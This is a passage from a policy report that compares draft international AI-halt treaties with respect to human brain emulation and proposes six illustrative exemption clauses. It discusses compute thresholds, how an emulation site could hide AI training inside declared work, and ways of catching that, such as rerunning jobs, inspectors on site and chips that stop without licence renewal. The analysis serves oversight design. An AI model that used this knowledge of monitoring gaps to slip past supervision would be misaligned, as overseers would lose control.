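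### Research beyond machine learning

The two drafts differ most in how they treat the research that would lead to an emulation. The annotated treaty restricts "research into computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning". If an emulation is an AI, copying a brain is a way of making one without machine learning, so the restriction seems to cover it. A neuroscientist could object that mapping a brain's wiring is biology, and becomes AI research only when somebody tries to run the result. The treaty leaves such questions to a Research Controls division, which would class each restricted activity as "controlled", meaning governments monitor it, or "banned", meaning nobody may fund, teach or publish it.

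The MIRI agreement does not contain that clause. It covers every branch of AI, but restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It also permits and encourages work on specific applications, including drug discovery and medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. A model of one brain circuit for testing epilepsy drugs should qualify. A whole human emulation is harder to classify because it would have the general cognitive capabilities of a human mind, even if a hospital used it only to test treatments.

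In the agreement's notes, Scher and colleagues write that governments might later restrict other approaches to AI if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Their examples include "connectomics" and "brain-inspired AI". Connectomics is the mapping of a brain's wiring, which every emulation project needs. The restriction would be conditional and appears only in non-binding commentary, but it means that permission to study brain wiring could end halfway through a project.

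Both drafts also restrict research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to make them. Emulation researchers are waiting for chips with more memory and faster links, which would also help AI developers. A long halt could therefore leave an emulation programme with roughly the hardware that existed when the halt began.

### Who could grant a carve-out

Neither draft relies only on fixed limits. *Article IV* of the annotated treaty lets an international agency authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology "and other activities". The agency's director-general must consider the activity safe, and two-thirds of its fifteen-member Executive Council, or ten members, must vote for it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats on the council but no veto. An emulation project to test psychiatric treatments could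 apply as medical technology, while one to create more capable researchers would have to fit under "other activities".

Under the MIRI agreement, a technical body grants the carve-outs, and any member of its Executive Council can veto them. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could stop an emulation project. A similar veto in the test ban treaty made the clause on peaceful nuclear explosions practically useless. The comparison is imperfect, because every party to that treaty could block an explosion, while an emulation project would have only two governments to persuade. But those two would also be rivals, and one might refuse a project that it expected to benefit the other.

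With a carve-out, a project could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval but no carve-out, and the annotated treaty is more lenient about these than the MIRI agreement. Under the treaty, a project may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days or give notice that it needs longer. The MIRI agreement requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. A team that invented a new way to fit neurons to recordings would have to get the method added to the list before using it.

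The carve-outs in both drafts cover only training runs, so chip monitoring, operating restrictions and research limits would still apply. An emulation project with permission to fit its model could still need a separate ruling that its research was lawful. Even with both, its position might not be secure, because the director-general can immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

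### Miotti's ban on human-level AI

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), applies much more clearly to human emulations. One of its six overlapping definitions of AI covers any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human".

Miotti's treaty would ban AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10^21 FLOP. A separate clause prohibits human-level AI, defined as AI that performs a wide variety of intellectual tasks at a human level, regardless of how much computing it needs. A human brain emulation faithful enough to be useful would violate that clause. A mouse emulation would not meet the definition, so only the computing limits would apply to it.

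The treaty has no procedure for exempting a particular project. Its members would review the limits at least once a year, and a future agency could lift the main limit, on computing, if there were compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely. That clause mentions only the computing limit, so an emulation project might also need the members to amend the separate ban.

### Aguirre's limits on running

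The drafts discussed so far count the computing used to make a system. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, also proposes limiting how fast a finished system runs. Governments would cap the total computing behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the rate at 10^20 FLOP/s, and could adjust both figures.

An emulation running at 10^18 FLOP/s would use 1% of the permitted rate and so be legal by this test, while one at 10^22 FLOP/s would need 100 times the permitted rate. But the essay applies the limit to whole systems of connected networks, so a hundred of the simpler emulations working together as a research team could reach it, as could one running at a hundred times natural speed.

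The total limit is more troublesome because of how Aguirre counts computation. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define a "compute causal graph" for each output, which contains every earlier computation that could have changed it. For a chatbot, that is mainly the training and the current conversation. An emulated person's next sentence could depend on anything that person had experienced, so the total would include every operation since the emulation started, along with the fitting and the processing of the scans, and could never go down. Even without counting the fitting, an emulation running at 10^18 FLOP/s would reach 10^27 FLOP after about 32 years, and one running at 10^22 FLOP/s would reach it after about 28 hours.

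Slowing the emulation down would help with the rate limit but not the total limit. At a hundredth of natural speed, the more detailed emulation would need 10^20 FLOP/s and just meet the rate limit. It would still reach the total limit after 28 hours of simulated life, which would take 116 days to run.

The table applies the main numerical limits to both emulations. The last three rows assume that an emulation's everyday learning counts as training, which is doubtful in every case. If it is not training, only the fitting would count towards those limits.

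| Limit | Level | Emulation at 10^18 FLOP/s | Emulation at 10^22 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored hardware, MIRI agreement and annotated treaty | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 63 times the limit | 631,000 times the limit |
| Aguirre's running limit | 10^20 FLOP/s | 1% of the limit | 100 times the limit |
| Aguirre's total limit | 10^27 FLOP | Reached in 32 years | Reached in 28 hours |
| Training ban, MIRI agreement and annotated treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Reached in 12 days | Reached in 100 seconds |
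| Extra duties under the AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Reached in 116 days | Reached in 17 minutes |
| Duties under SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Reached in 3.2 years | Reached in 2.8 hours |

An emulation that stayed under Aguirre's caps would still be supervised. Any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, the speed the simplest human emulation requires, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives a looser example, in which closer scrutiny of a cluster begins at 10^20 FLOP/s.

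Aguirre also sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. An emulated expert would score highly on all three, so its builders would need a government's approval before training it. Before deploying it, they would have to guarantee its alignment with human values and fit a "non-removable killswitch". These precautions are reasonable for a machine but would be disturbing to impose on a person, if an emulation turned out to be one. The proposal's safe harbours for small, narrow or passive systems reduce a developer's legal liability but do not raise the caps.

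### Which texts mention emulation

None of the provisions discussed here mentions brain emulation. Aguirre mentions "mind uploads" once, in a list of things people hope to get from superintelligence, and counts them among the technologies with both huge benefits and immense risks. The proposed caps do not refer to them. The notes to the MIRI agreement refer to connectomics, but that is only a step towards emulation.

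This silence is not evidence of a decision about emulation. Scher and colleagues thank Soares, among others, for comments on their agreement, and Soares hopes that scientists will build emulations during a pause. His comments don't show that the drafters meant to leave room for emulation, or that he accepted wording that might prevent it. The acknowledgements state that the people named do not necessarily endorse the views in the text.

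## Drafting an exemption for emulation, and the case against having one

None of the draft bans mentions emulation, so a government that wanted to allow it would have to write the exemption itself. It would first have to answer people who oppose one.

### An emulation as the thing the ban forbids

The test ban's negotiators could permit simulation because a simulated explosion destroys nothing, but a working simulation of a mind does much of what the mind does. A successful human emulation would be a human-level intelligence running on a computer, which is close to what supporters of an AI ban want to delay. Miotti's treaty would delay human-level AI until the international community is confident of controlling it, and makes no exception for emulation. Scher and colleagues aim their agreement at superintelligence, but they also want the halt to begin before anyone builds AI that can automate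 AI research, and an emulated computer scientist could do that research.

Soares thinks emulation is far less risky than AI. Nobody can yet give a trained AI a chosen goal or fully explain its decisions, whereas a faithful emulation would start with the values of the person it copies. Even critics who consider emulation research harmful accept this.

The defence works for a faithful copy running at about human speed. But an emulation's owners could run it a hundred times faster, make thousands of copies or edit it to be cleverer. Editing could change the values that made it seem safe. The defence is also weaker for a copy with gaps. If builders cannot measure how some part of the brain changes with experience, they may fill the gap with machine learning, training a substitute on whatever makes the model perform well. Critics argue that this makes the model more capable without making it much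 more human. Such an emulation might match the original person for half a minute and then diverge. Builders could leave learning out, but the result could not form new memories and might be no more useful than a chatbot.

### Turning the site over to AI training

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the most their agreement allows for one training run. They assume that the chips work on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. Schons puts the simplest human-scale brain model at about 20,000 GPUs. If those were H100s, the same site could reach the limit in

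2 years × 16 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 14 hours.

In a little over two days it could do as much computing as went into training DeepSeek-R1.

The MIRI agreement already allows a similar risk. It would let much larger data centres, some with more than 100,000 chips, keep running existing AI, and it relies on monitoring to prevent them from training new AI. One more site with 20,000 chips would add little to the total. But an emulation site would have to keep the fast links that inspectors could slow elsewhere, so it would be one of the few places ready for training at any moment. That is a good reason to supervise it more strictly than other sites, but not to forbid it if the supervision works.

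### Brain research as a help to AI

Critics of emulation research worry most that, long before anyone could emulate a whole person, researchers would understand parts of the brain well enough for AI developers to copy them. They argue that a programme does harm when it has solved anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem, and that most programmes would stall in that range. They cite Flourish, a company with about $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has described the aim as discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

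Another sceptic, who doubts that emulation will arrive before human-level AI, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would speed up AI by only about a day, because AI developers have taken little from neuroscience so far. That estimate assumes an unrestricted AI industry making rapid progress without such help. Under a compute cap, better algorithms would be the main way to make AI more capable, so a discovery about how brains learn could matter much more. Scher and colleagues note that today's AI needs far more data than a person does, which suggests that much better algorithms exist, and the brain is an obvious place to look for them.

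Some critics make an exception for connectomics, because a map of the brain's wiring does not reveal the rules by which brains learn. A government could therefore permit mapping freely and restrict research on learning rules. This would reduce the risk, but a useful emulation eventually needs those rules. Supervising the machine cannot fully answer this objection, because researchers can take what they have learned elsewhere.

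### One exemption leading to others

A policy paper related to Miotti's treaty suggested letting a multinational consortium exceed the compute cap. One reader of the treaty objected that people can accept a limit that applies to everyone, but not one that exempts a privileged group. The reader argued that if exceeding the cap is safe, every government will want an exemption for its own important projects, and if it is dangerous, the consortium should not do it either. In the test ban talks, China's request to keep peaceful nuclear explosions similarly led India to ask for the same right.

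Lawyers who work on AI thresholds see exemptions more favourably. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) advised a California working group that arguments about a threshold often stem from its effect on one kind of organisation, and that explicitly exempting that kind can settle the argument without changing the threshold. By the same reasoning, a cap with no exemption for emulation might create pressure to raise the cap for everyone. However, Weil and colleagues were discussing laws that require tests and reports, and a mistaken exemption from a ban could do much more damage.

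The reader's dilemma is hardest to escape when the exempt group does exactly what the ban forbids others to do, as a consortium building AI would. An emulation project can argue that its work is different, but other governments will believe this only if inspectors can confirm it.

### How a fixed exemption decays

The American export limits of the 1990s became too strict as ordinary computers caught up with them. A fixed exemption from an AI ban would instead become too loose, because AI developers would learn to do more with a machine of the exempt size.

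Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They placed 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, using their results on 38 tests, and related capability to training with the formula

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*.

Here *C* is a model's capability and *F* is the number of operations used to train it. The number *k* says how much extra computing helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimated *k* at 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

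e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

After three years the factor is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, so an emulation site with 20,000 H100s could train an AI that would have needed 4.3 million H100s three years earlier.

Other estimates are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold yearly gain, as do Scher and colleagues, which compounds to 27-fold over three years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates a two- to sixfold yearly gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines several estimates into a yearly gain of about 2.5-fold, mainly for running trained models.

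The final column below shows how long a safety margin would last if a dangerous AI at first needed ten times as much computing as the exempt site could supply.

| Source | Yearly gain | Gain over three years | Time until a tenfold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 216 | 15 months |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 | 27 | 25 months |
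| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 16 | 30 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 8 to 216 | 15 to 40 months |

These rates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year, depending on the family of models, and they warn that the true rate may differ between small and large training runs. All the estimates come from years when AI research was unrestricted, so an effective research ban should slow the decay. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

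Changes made after a review have to take effect before the margin runs out. If the authority reviews the exemption every year and needs six months to change it, up to 18 months can pass between an advance and the response. To stay safe, the site would need a margin of almost 15-fold if the yearly gain is sixfold, or about fivefold if it is threefold. The MIRI agreement plans a review conference every three years, which would require a margin of 216-fold at the faster rate or 27-fold at the slower one. The agreement's technical body would therefore have to use its power to change the limits sooner.

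Inspectors would also have less time to react each year. The site that needs 14 hours to reach the training limit today could train an equally capable AI in about four minutes after three years of sixfold annual gains, or in about half an hour with threefold gains. The agreement gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. A surprise visit would by then come too late, so supervisors would have to prevent a forbidden program from starting.

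Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, argue that decay of this kind matters less than it seems because better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing. Those developers stay ahead and can use their AI to build defences, so on this view governments need only control the most advanced models of the day. This argument is reasonable where AI development continues under rules, but in a complete halt nobody is moving ahead and building defences, while the computing needed for a dangerous AI keeps falling.

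To keep the danger constant, the authority would have to cut the site's computing every year by the same factor, but emulating a human brain would still take as much computing as before. Better emulation software might reduce that requirement, but nobody can predict when it will arrive. Without it, a project that began with ten times the computing it needed would fall below its minimum in 15 months at the sixfold rate. To last ten years at the threefold rate, it would have to begin with 59,000 times what it needed.

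A long project can have a stable machine only if the machine's size stays fixed and supervision tightens as AI algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends a similar approach for AI laws in general, treating a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny. The exemption would still have to end if supervision could no longer keep up with those improvements.

### A draft in six clauses

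The clauses below are illustrations written for this report. No government or researcher has proposed them, and the numbers would need to be negotiated. Each clause has two wordings.

Weil and colleagues list five choices that anyone designing an exemption has to make: whether applicants must prove their case or get the benefit of the doubt; whether the applicant, an independent certifier or a regulator decides; whether the exemption is permanent or temporary; whether it follows a formula or a broader judgement; and whether it takes effect automatically or only after a review. Under most AI rules, a generous answer to some of these would do little harm, but the stricter answer is usually safer for a site that could break the ban within a day.

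### Clause 1: What the ban covers

- Wording A: "AI system" does not include a computer model of a brain.
- Wording B: The limits on AI apply to brain emulations. A licensed project may nevertheless run one copy of an emulation of one scanned brain, no faster than the original, if it reproduces recordings that the project did not use to fit it. The project may not alter the emulation to increase its abilities.

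The history of American stockpile stewardship is a reason to prefer wording B. The test ban left simulation outside its scope, and simulation grew from maintaining old warheads to supporting plans for new ones without any change in the rules. Wording A would also tempt AI developers to describe their neural networks as models of a brain.

Wording B would disappoint some supporters of emulation because it lets a hospital study epilepsy but does not permit the enhanced researchers who Soares and Yudkowsky hope will solve alignment. Governments would have to decide separately whether to allow those researchers, after studying an ordinary emulation.

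The authority should track how many of the model's parameters come from measurements of the brain and how many from training. If the trained share grows from one report to the next, the project is turning into AI development.

### Clause 2: Who may hold the exemption

- Wording A: Any organisation may use the exemption if it declares that its machine runs only brain emulations.
- Wording B: Only a project licensed by the authority may use the exemption. The licence names the site, its operator, its owners and everyone with access to the machine, and it ends if the owners change.

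In 1996, Silicon Graphics screened its own customer and ended up supplying computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. This is a strong argument for B. The dispute over the Israeli universities' computers also suggests licensing one large shared site instead of several small ones.

The list of applicants would show signs that the exemption was not working as intended. An organisation that had lost its licence might return through an affiliate, as Arzamas-16 obtained its IBM computers through Ofort. Or the number of licences might grow while nobody published a closer match between an emulation and a real brain.

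### Clause 3: The size limit

- Wording A: The site may contain no more than 20,000 H100s or their equivalent.
- Wording B: The site may perform no more than 10^18 FLOP/s, whatever chips it contains. The authority sets separate limits on memory and on the links between chips, at no more than one and a half times what the current emulation has been shown to need.

The experience with MTOPS, which ignored memory and links, favours B. B also suits a brain model, because the model needs many chips largely for their memory. At full speed, 20,000 H100s can do about twenty times as much arithmetic as the simplest human emulation requires.

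The MIRI agreement would already let inspectors cap the rate at which chips operate. Capping this site at 10^18 FLOP/s would lengthen the time it needs to reach the training limit from 14 hours to about 12 days. The cap would slow a simple emulation little once it was running, although fitting it would take longer. A more detailed emulation would need a much higher cap, which would remove most of this protection.

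Inspectors should be suspicious if a team asks for more arithmetic but no more memory, because an AI developer would have more use for that than a neuroscientist would.

### Clause 4: Who revises the limits, and when

- Wording A: The authority may change the limits whenever it considers a change necessary.
- Wording B: Every year a technical office measures how much computing it takes to train an AI of a fixed ability. If the amount has fallen, supervision tightens according to a published scale. If the amount halves between reviews, the office may act at once, but the governing council must confirm the change within 30 days. No revision may extend the exemption to a model that is not copied from a brain.

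American officials tended to put off reviewing the export limits until manufacturers complained, so fixed review dates are safer than letting officials choose when to review. Weil and colleagues also recommend regular reviews, carried out by a named body with the necessary expertise and data. They think the law should state its purpose and limit what revisions can change, so that companies can plan ahead and officials cannot stretch the law beyond what lawmakers intended. The last sentence of B applies that idea to an exemption.

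National law could still make B slow. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, which takes several months to several years. The agency can skip these steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait before a new rule takes effect when it tightened controls on AI chips in October 2023. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to say explicitly that the office may change the supervision as well as the numbers.

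The May 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, shows how a law can automatically keep up with better algorithms. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model expected to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. The weakness is that nobody can measure an AI's abilities before it is trained. Scher and colleagues' technical body would test the models developers train within the legal limits, and the office in B could use the same results.

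A late measurement, or a change to the limits after a request from the project but without a new measurement, would be a warning that the clause was failing.

### Clause 5: Supervision

- Wording A: Officials may visit the site at any time to confirm that the chips are there.
- Wording B: Inspectors employed by the authority work at the site, and no program runs without their approval. They rerun a random sample of the project's work on a separate machine and test the emulation against brain recordings that the project has not seen.

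American visits to foreign buyers in the 1990s usually established where a computer was but not what it was doing, so visits like these would not be enough. Rerunning declared work, one of the methods in the MIRI agreement, could catch a project that reported a brain simulation while running something else, if the inspectors had a large enough machine and exact records of the original run. Testing the program against unseen recordings would help with a different kind of cheating, in which the program is the declared one but no longer models anybody's brain.

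Wording B raises a privacy problem that supervising a weather computer did not. If the emulation is faithful, its data contain the scanned person's memories, and inspectors who can read everything on the machine might be able to read those too. That person would have to agree to this beforehand.

Aarne and Petrie propose paying teams to try to sabotage the factories that make secure chips, to find weaknesses before real saboteurs do. The authority could test an emulation site in a similar way by having a team hide a small AI training job among the project's normal work. If the inspectors missed it, the authority would learn that its supervision was failing before a real offender found out.

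### Clause 6: Renewal and loss

- Wording A: The exemption lasts until the authority finds that the project has broken the rules.
- Wording B: The project's licence lasts five years and can be renewed. The chips stop working unless inspectors renew their permission every week. If the licence ends, the project must halt the emulation and preserve its saved state.

Supervision of the Delhi weather computer probably lapsed when the export threshold rose, whereas the assessment of American warheads forces officials to reach a decision every year. Both cases favour giving an emulation exemption an expiry date.

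Wording B uses two periods because neuroscientists need to plan years ahead, while inspectors should never have to trust the machine for long. The one-week interval is shorter than the 12 days that a site held to 10^18 FLOP/s would need to reach the training limit. It would have to shrink as algorithms improved, since threefold gains each year would cut those 12 days to about ten hours after three years.

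Aarne and Petrie describe chips that a supervisor can disable by not renewing their operating licence. Scher and colleagues think a version that could withstand government tampering would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site to be able to cut the power.

Renewing the five-year licence should not require every government's consent, since a similar rule made the test ban's provision for peaceful nuclear explosions unusable. The project must preserve the emulation's saved state so that halting the emulation, which might be a person, does not destroy it.

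Weekly renewal would be failing if it became a formality. This would be evident if the inspectors' records included reports of serious problems but the chips had never stopped.
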